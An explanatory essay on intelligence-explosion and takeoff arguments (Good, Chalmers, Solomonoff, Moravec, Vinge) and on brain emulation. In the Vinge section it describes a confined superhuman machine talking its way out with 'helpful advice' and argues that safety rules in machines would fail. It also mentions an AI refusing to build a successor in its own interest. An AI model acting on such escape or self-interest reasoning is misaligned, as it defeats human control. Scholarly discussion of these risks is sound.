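# Transhuman technology and the idea of a sudden intelligence takeoff

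## What transhuman technology and takeoff mean

Transhuman technology is technology that would produce minds beyond the present human range, either by building machines that think or by altering human brains. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have predicted such minds within a few decades. They think the step from roughly human intelligence to something far above it could take only weeks or months, and that the outcome for humanity depends on whether the new minds value human interests. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call the loop behind it recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

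The word "transhuman" comes from transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to end ageing and expand human mental and physical capacities. In the movement's *Transhumanist FAQ*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2003) used "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that it would no longer be unambiguously human, and "transhuman" for forms between human and posthuman. He conceded that "transhuman" is too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers already qualify.

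The FAQ mentions four routes to such minds. Artificial intelligence would build a mind as software, without copying any particular brain. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would run a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Brain implants would connect a living brain directly to a computer. Genetic enhancement would raise intelligence by altering genes or selecting among embryos.

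These routes differ considerably in speed. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a series of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. An engineer can copy and edit software in an afternoon, so most of the argument about sudden change concerns AI and, to a lesser degree, emulations, which would also be software.

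### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field of thought. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. The usual baseline for comparison is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it.

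Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) noted in their survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, that most accounts define "intelligence" only informally. They quote an early definition by Bostrom, which requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They also report a more exact attempt by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, who defines intelligence as the ability to reliably hit small targets in large spaces of possibilities. For example, engineers can find a way to arrange atoms into a working car, though hardly any of the possible arrangements would produce one.

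A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, by baking more cakes or by baking better cakes. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, uses the comparison to explain the forms of superintelligence that Bostrom's book separates:

- **Faster.** A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does in less time. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought would fit into about nine hours, and the outside world would seem almost to stand still. Bostrom's case for this form rests on hardware: electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Those ratios compare parts, though. A program may need far more steps than a brain for the same thought, so the figures show that there is room for speed without fixing how much of it a machine mind would get.
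- **More numerous.** A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. Where a task does not divide, numbers help little. A person who thought and acted ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner.
- **Better in kind.** A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, in the way that human reasoning is beyond other animals. Extra time or extra animals would not close that gap.

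Adding more minds may not produce much more progress. One commenter on the *Superintelligence 5* notes used an unpublished count from four lists of major advances to claim that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and that adding scientists had therefore achieved almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries, and one of them knew of no evidence that could distinguish between the explanations. This matters because software is so easy to copy that a collective superintelligence might come first. But Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. A mind that was only fast, for instance, could use its extra time to design a better one.

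### Three separate questions

People who disagree about "the singularity" are often answering different questions. One is when a given level of AI will arrive, and a forecast of that date is a timeline. Another is how quickly things go afterwards. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence; a hard or fast takeoff is too quick for society to respond to, and a soft or slow one leaves time for a response. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* puts the issue plainly, asking whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or whether AI nearly as capable will exist many years earlier. (This version also looks at the approach to human level, which a strict definition of takeoff leaves out.)

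Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the term "safe AGI" and say that such a system should at least act in line with values that nearly all humans share, for example by not destroying humanity or forcibly reprogramming people's brains.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A long timeline can end in a hard takeoff. Researchers might fail for decades before somebody finds the missing idea in 2095, and machines might then go from human level to superintelligence in three weeks. A short timeline can also lead to a soft takeoff. Machines might reach human level in 2030 but not superintelligence until 2070, because every further improvement needs slow experiments and new factories.

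Authors combine the answers in different ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects AI to transform the world later this century through a soft takeoff in which many sectors adjust together, though he does not rule out a harder one led by a single project. He also thinks, as a separate matter, that an AI in control of the Earth might well not respect human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the economist Robin Hanson suggests AGI could make the economy double in months instead of years, but doubts that this would be a major risk to humanity and compares it to the Industrial Revolution.

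The answer to one question can be evidence about another even when the two are logically independent. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a "hardware overhang", in which computers keep improving before anyone can write the software for AGI. When someone does write it, there may be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies, perhaps at far above human speed. This argument implies that AGI is more likely to arrive suddenly if it arrives late. It assumes that developers won't already be using all the hardware they can get, but a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought they probably would be.

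Writers also disagree about whether a slower takeoff would be better. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that often discusses AI risk, reports that the writer Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec both thought a soft takeoff would be safer and easier to engineer. A slower takeoff gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a contrary argument that a soft takeoff leaves room for many competing AGIs, and that the systems least constrained by goals such as respect for human values might win.

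### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Writers agree that a hard takeoff is one that happens too fast for society to react, but they disagree on how fast that is. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that guesses for a hard takeoff ranged from a few milliseconds to weeks or months. Sotala and Yampolskiy adopted their distinction between hard and soft takeoff but deliberately extended the period for a hard one to a few years, reasoning that even this might be too little time for society to react properly. Bostrom's book uses three categories instead of two.

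| Source | Slow or soft | Moderate | Fast or hard | Where "weeks to months" falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | decades or centuries | months or years | minutes to days | weeks: between fast and moderate; months: moderate |
| Bugaj and Goertzel | slow enough for people to keep interacting with the AI as it improves | no such category | months or less | hard |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | as in Bugaj and Goertzel | no such category | a few years or less | hard |

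So a six-week takeoff is hard in two of these schemes and has no label in Bostrom's. A two-year takeoff is hard for Sotala and Yampolskiy, moderate for Bostrom, and presumably soft for Bugaj and Goertzel. Two people could predict the same events and still disagree about whether the takeoff would be fast. Other definitions vary too. The LessWrong entry gives "minutes, days, or months" for a hard takeoff, and an AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives days or even hours for a fast one.

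Definitions of takeoff also differ in their start and end points. Bostrom measures from human-level general machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Between the two he places what he calls the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and then the level at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation. Bugaj and Goertzel measure the leap from an intelligence that people can understand to one that they cannot. Sotala and Yampolskiy's hard takeoff ends with an AGI in effective control of the world. A machine might become superintelligent in a week but need years to gain that control, or never seek it. Any figure for takeoff speed therefore needs a stated start and end point.

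A takeoff can also change speed partway through. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine a soft takeoff that lulls everyone into a false sense of security for ten years, until a hardware breakthrough turns it hard. Partial automation could produce the same effect. Suppose that AI research needs both human and machine work, and that the machine share takes almost no time. When machines do half of the work, people still need half of the original time for the rest, so research goes at most twice as fast. When people do only 1 per cent, it can go 100 times as fast as wholly human research, or fifty times as fast as at the halfway stage. (Sotala and Yampolskiy write "ninety-nine times faster", which fits the comparison with wholly human research.) An observer at the halfway stage would have seen the speed of research only double, with nearly all of the acceleration still to come. The calculation assumes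 that nothing else, such as the time an experiment takes to run, becomes the bottleneck as people do less of the work.

### Three kinds of growth

Arguments about takeoff depend on the shape of a growth curve, and the simplest way to compare shapes is by how long each doubling takes. If a quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after one year, linear growth adds 1 every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before; in the last column of the table, it takes half as long.

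| Doublings | Size reached | Linear: years elapsed | Exponential: years elapsed | Faster than exponential: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 5 | 1.938 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1.998 |

The tenth doubling alone takes 512 years in the linear case, one year in the exponential case and about 17 hours in the last. The total time in the last column never exceeds two years, however many doublings are added. Mathematicians call such growth singular, because the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. That date depends strongly on the rule. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 50 per cent less, the date moves from year two to year ten. Some growth is faster than any exponential but has no such date. If the doublings take one year, then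 a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every moment.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a process that could follow the pattern in the table's last column, which they call a "speed explosion". An AGI that thinks at human speed designs hardware on which it can run faster, so each new generation takes less time to design. If every generation doubles the AGI's speed and requires the same amount of thought, the intervals halve exactly as in the table. No physical process can reach infinite speed, and they expect this one to stop when it hits physical limits. They add that the AGI's dependence on human help in making the hardware would also limit the pace.

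A soft takeoff could still be fast by these measures. According to CeSIA's textbook, it might show up as an economy growing by 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 10 per cent it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 30 per cent in well under three.

"Singularity", the popular name for the whole subject, blurs these distinctions. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanatory text on "friendly AI", lists three meanings. The first is the intelligence explosion, with its feedback loop. The second is an event horizon, a point beyond which people cannot predict what minds superior to their own will do. The third is accelerating change, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil has done most to popularize. He argues that people expect technology to advance linearly, while information technology advances exponentially, so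 the future will differ from the present more than they expect. But in steady exponential growth each doubling takes as long as the last, so no date is special. A steady exponential trend in computing is therefore not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion, which would require the doubling time to shrink.

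## 1965 to 1993: Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's thirty-year forecast

### Good's argument

Good's argument does not rest on a trend in computing. It starts from a definition. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His reasoning takes up one paragraph of a monograph that deals mostly with memory and meaning in the brain:

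1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so that machine could design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines could design better ones still. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

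The claim about design follows from the definition, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, or that each successor will be able to find the next improvement. Good only implied that the process repeats, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good also didn't say how long the explosion would take.

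The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people design and manufacture computers, and a machine better than the best engineer might still achieve less than all of them together.

Good answered one objection to building the machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two. If he was right, the human-level stage would be short, because anyone who could afford a human-level machine would need only twice the money for an ultraintelligent one.

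The condition about docility is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it has to be cooperative before they know how to make it so. Good expected its instructors to teach it much as they would a child, with positive and negative reinforcement, but he did not explain why this would make it docile. He left the condition out when he repeated the "last invention" claim in his conclusions. Chalmers's well-known quotation of the passage, discussed below, also stops just before the condition.

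Good cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that the value could be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. Yet the monograph opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

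He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did. His guesses about the technology have lasted better than the date: he expected a very large artificial neural network, running in parallel, that would learn language from experience and reinforcement. (He also expected its artificial neurons to communicate by miniature radio.)

### Chalmers's reconstruction

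The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

- There will be AI before long.
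- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which are deliberately cautious readings. He thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps, but his argument as stated does not establish a takeoff of weeks or months.

Every premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. Chalmers keeps the definition this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would amount to the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

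Chalmers offers two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to reproduce. Chalmers thinks the balance still favours AI, but he concedes that every path to it had proved surprisingly hard.

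The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but no refinement of it yields a child far beyond the human range. Chalmers thinks ordinary software and machine learning probably are extendible. Brain emulation may not be, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one, although fast emulations could help to find an extendible method.

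The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if returns diminish as in Chalmers's own example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer. Good's observation that a better designer can design something better is true in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which one we are in.

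Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in design ability can have very large effects, and suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. I don't think this example gives his thesis much support, since it concerns one advance by one exceptional person. The thesis has to hold at every generation, including later ones that face harder problems than Turing did.

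The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. Whether growth looks proportionate depends on the scale. For example, a quantity that rises by 10 per cent each generation rises by a constant amount on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers therefore gives a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It needs some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link could be strong for science but weak for wisdom, in which case an explosion in programming ability would leave wisdom roughly unchanged.

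Chalmers thought the argument was most likely to fail because of a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. Good had come across a version of this in a science fiction story, where a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

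### How shrinking intervals add up

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion that Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe. Either could happen without the other. The speed explosion is the one with a timetable, and Chalmers quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. Once machines of human ability do the research, the doublings therefore take two years, one year, six months and so on:

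2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

This is the halving pattern from the earlier table of growth rates, except that the first doubling takes two years instead of one. The twentieth doubling takes two minutes.

The calculation assumes that machines a million times faster than the first ones can be built and put to work within two minutes of the previous generation, so manufacturing must speed up as much as thinking does. It also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last, even after the easy improvements have been made, and that research never has to wait for an experiment, a delivery or a person.

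If making and installing each generation instead takes three months, however fast the designers think, twenty doublings take nine years. The later doublings come about three months apart, so growth is exponential and very fast but never becomes infinite. Ord argues more generally that growth cannot be singular unless the time for one round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses its estimate.

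### Solomonoff's model

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. The four-year series is not in Solomonoff's paper, however. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a pair of equations in which money buys artificial researchers and the researchers make computing cheaper:

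dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial, with the original human community counted as 1, and x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The left-hand sides are rates of change, so in the first equation the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and in the second computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, which he believed was the rate in 1985.

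Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because c is squared, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive spending. Solomonoff put that date at 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equation directly gives figures about a tenth of a year lower.) Cutting spending a hundredfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

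For R = 0.1, the equation gives this course:

| Size of research community (human community = 1) | Time for the cost of computing to halve | Time left before the singular date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 5 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1.5 days | 4 days |

Most of the eleven years pass before the community is ten times its original size. Large increases happen within weeks only at the end, where the equations are least believable. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He claimed only that a hundredfold increase within the eleven years was very likely.

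His model assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that each halving of cost is no harder than the one before. It also assumes that new kinds of hardware will keep arriving, as transistors followed vacuum tubes. For technologies not yet discovered, he admitted to relying on faith in past performance. In an afterthought, he suggested that his assumption about researchers might have been too cautious. Two people can exchange ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other, so a machine ten times as big might do much more than ten times the work.

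Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of repeated halving would cut that to 100 million dollars. On his figures, the countdown to the singular date would start in 2025 and, with spending of ten million dollars a year, end in about 2036. These estimates covered only hardware, and the software needed a general theory of problem solving, for which he allowed one to fifty years.

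He compared the result to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, computers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year. He thought very intelligent machines might help by explaining new technologies and predicting their social effects, but he was not certain that people would use the predictions wisely.

### How little speed-up is enough

The intervals can add up to a finite time even if they do not halve. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and speed would become infinite in a finite time.

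Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then replaced this with a more general rule, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1. The exponent sets how strongly the present level x drives further growth. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. For any exponent above 1, even 1.01, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n.

The formula also gives the length of each doubling, which makes it possible to compare Moravec's exponents with the four-year series:

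| Exponent | How much shorter each doubling is than the last | Total time, if the first doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent | 4 years |
| 1.1 | 6.7 per cent | about 30 years |
| 1.01 | 0.7 per cent | about 290 years |
| 1 | no shorter | no finite total |

A very small gain at each step is enough for a singular date to exist, but that date may be centuries away. An exponent above 1 therefore does not by itself imply a fast takeoff.

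### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name and a deadline. At a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways in which it might happen:

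- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge saw the variety of routes as a further reason for confidence. But he also said that all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would hold back three of the four.

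Vinge based his date mainly on the hardware trend. He cited a 1992 workshop on thinking machines at which most participants accepted that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than generally believed, which would put the computers of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought it would arrive only once hardware was well beyond the brain's. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

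Vinge based his argument about speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by testing ideas in their heads. He argued that minds able to run such tests at much higher speed would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals, and would create still more intelligent minds in less time. He wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and said that he had only analogies to offer. The evolutionary analogy gives some reason to expect faster progress, but not to expect it within a month rather than a decade.

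Vinge used "singularity" in the event-horizon sense. He wrote that science fiction writers had noticed the problem early, because their careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable at a point that kept moving closer to the present. He distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which think faster than humans, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which also think better, much as Bostrom later distinguished speed from quality superintelligence. Vinge thought most speculation was about the weak kind. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight, and people are in the same position as the dog when they try to foresee what a strongly superhuman mind would do.

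That is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but Vinge thought some things about the world beyond the singularity could be known. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

### Could events be guided?

Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Chalmers heard much the same in an informal conversation with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that their government would not block AI+, because a foreign power might then build it.

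Vinge also doubted that people could control superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining them so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for each minute of the masters' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He argued that building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

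The argument about rules depends on how much ability a machine loses by being made safe, and Vinge gave no estimate. If the loss were small, buyers might well prefer the safer machine. Still, Vinge directly challenged the condition in Good's paper. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he thought human extinction was possible.

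Vinge thought people could still influence the starting conditions, even if it was unclear how best to do so. He suggested what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to make people more capable. He thought this was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. His proposals included teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, better tools for group work, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He wanted researchers to take this work as seriously as AI, but did not propose cutting AI research.

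Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safe, but reported that he had not. He wrote that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans carry an evolutionary inheritance of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. He was sure only that these approaches deserved consideration and might give people more options.

### The forecast in 2026

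Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. By then nobody had created a mind superior to humans in general, and the human era had not ended, so the thirty-year prediction was wrong. His wider range of 2005 to 2030 could still prove correct, since nothing of the kind happened before 2005 and, at the end of 2026, four years remain.

Machines have begun to do some of the design work on which Vinge's forecast depends. Vinge had said that if there were to be no singularity, he would expect hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Ord reports that AI systems have since designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. He describes these as minor examples of partial automation. They count against the idea that machines cannot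 do design work at all, but they fall short of the event that Vinge predicted and of the starting point for Solomonoff's timeline, when machines can match the whole research community.

Vinge's claim about the days or months after the first superhuman machine appears is still untested, because no such machine has been built. If one were built in 2029, it would confirm his dates but not his claim about how fast change would follow.

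## 1993 to 2014: brain emulation, implants and genetic enhancement

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from scratch. Over the next two decades, researchers worked out in more detail what it would take to copy a brain into software, connect a brain to a computer, or change the genes that shape it. The speed of a takeoff by any of these routes depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to produce improved minds that can start the next round of improvement. For example, ten rounds in six months would allow about 18 days for each.

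### Scan, translate, simulate

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what whole brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussion into a roadmap with three steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces and image them finely enough to show the connections between neurons.
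2. **Translate.** Software corrects the distortions in the images, traces each neuron from one piece to the next, and identifies the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. It also estimates how each part behaves and stores the results in a database.
3. **Simulate.** A computer runs the resulting model, probably with a simulated body and surroundings.

An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to reproduce the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

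Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the builders of a brain emulation would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. Thought should follow from those, even if the builders did not know how the brain produces it. In practice they would still need some theory to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

It is much less clear how small the parts in the inventory have to be. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum mechanics, and the consensus at the workshop was for levels four to six. A level-four model includes the connections between neurons, their firing and the changing state of their synapses. A level-six model adds the electrical state of cell membranes and the concentrations of various chemicals. Two participants thought that early emulations might also need to include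 the states or positions of protein complexes.

For levels four to six, the participants wanted a scan that resolves blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A 1.2-litre human brain contains about 10²¹ of these blocks. Storing one byte for each would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering to the brain's larger behaviour. Computers have this property, since a programmer can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation too. The evidence on whether brains have it was mixed. Experimenters had influenced sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects.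 But people think coherently even though their brains are noisy, which suggests that most small disturbances do not.

### Copies, speed and the next round

A working emulation would consist of data and a program, so anyone with both and enough hardware could start a second copy. Running the program at ten times the brain's speed would give the emulated person ten years of experience in each calendar year. A hundred copies at that speed could do a thousand years of work annually without being any cleverer than the original. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, and Robin Hanson has described a whole economy based on them.

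The generation time depends on the kind of improvement. Making another copy takes only as long as transferring the data, while speeding up every copy requires more efficient code or better hardware. Better hardware is subject to the manufacturing delays that limit any speed explosion.

Making an emulation qualitatively smarter would be harder. The roadmap's approach is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but that also means the emulation's builders might have no theory to guide them when they tried to improve it. They could still experiment more freely than a surgeon, by altering one copy, testing it, and returning to the saved original if the change did harm. If the emulation ran fast, a test that would take months with a living person might take hours.

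Emulation could therefore support a takeoff within months, but only once someone had built a working emulation. Bostrom expected more advance warning of emulation than of AI, because researchers would probably emulate a worm, an insect and a mouse before a person. He made an exception for the case in which accurate models of neurons arrive last. The scans and computers would already exist, and an emulation that had never worked properly might start working as soon as someone corrected the final error.

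### How far the mapping has got

A connectome is a map of all the connections between neurons in a nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress up to September 2025. The table combines their findings with the usual rounded estimates of each animal's neuron count.

| Animal | Neurons | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Connectome complete; models with a simulated body reproduce specific behaviours |
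| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged and traced by software; people are correcting the errors |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Several connectomes complete; whole-brain models reproduce known circuit dynamics |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Recordings of activity in about a million neurons of the cortex; no complete connectome |
| Human | about 86 billion | No complete connectome; simulations approach human scale but use simplified neurons |

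A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Another drop by the same factor would reduce the total to about $52 billion. These figures are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate, and take more human work to check.

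A wiring diagram, or connectome, also leaves out much of what determines how a circuit behaves. Most connectomes contain little information about the molecules that set the strength of a synapse. Recordings of activity could help fill the gap, but no method has yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Data on both structure and activity from the same individual are very rare, and inferring one from the other remains unsolved.

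Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible, while recordings of single cells continue to cover only a small part of them. Bostrom thought an emulation might arrive abruptly in a similar case, where the neuron models came last. But this doesn't mean a human emulation is imminent, because the maps are also far from complete.

Forecasts of the date are therefore imprecise. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many possible futures with different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Emulation tended to arrive earlier in simulations where a fairly coarse model was good enough. If the workshop's two pessimists were right about proteins, the later dates deserve more weight.

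### Brain implants

The argument for implants is that computers and brains are good at different things. A computer has perfect recall, does arithmetic quickly and transmits data at high speed, so a person directly connected to one might outperform either alone. *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his reasons for doubting this: brain surgery is dangerous, the senses are already hard to improve on as a way of getting information into the brain, and the brain is probably limited by its own processing.

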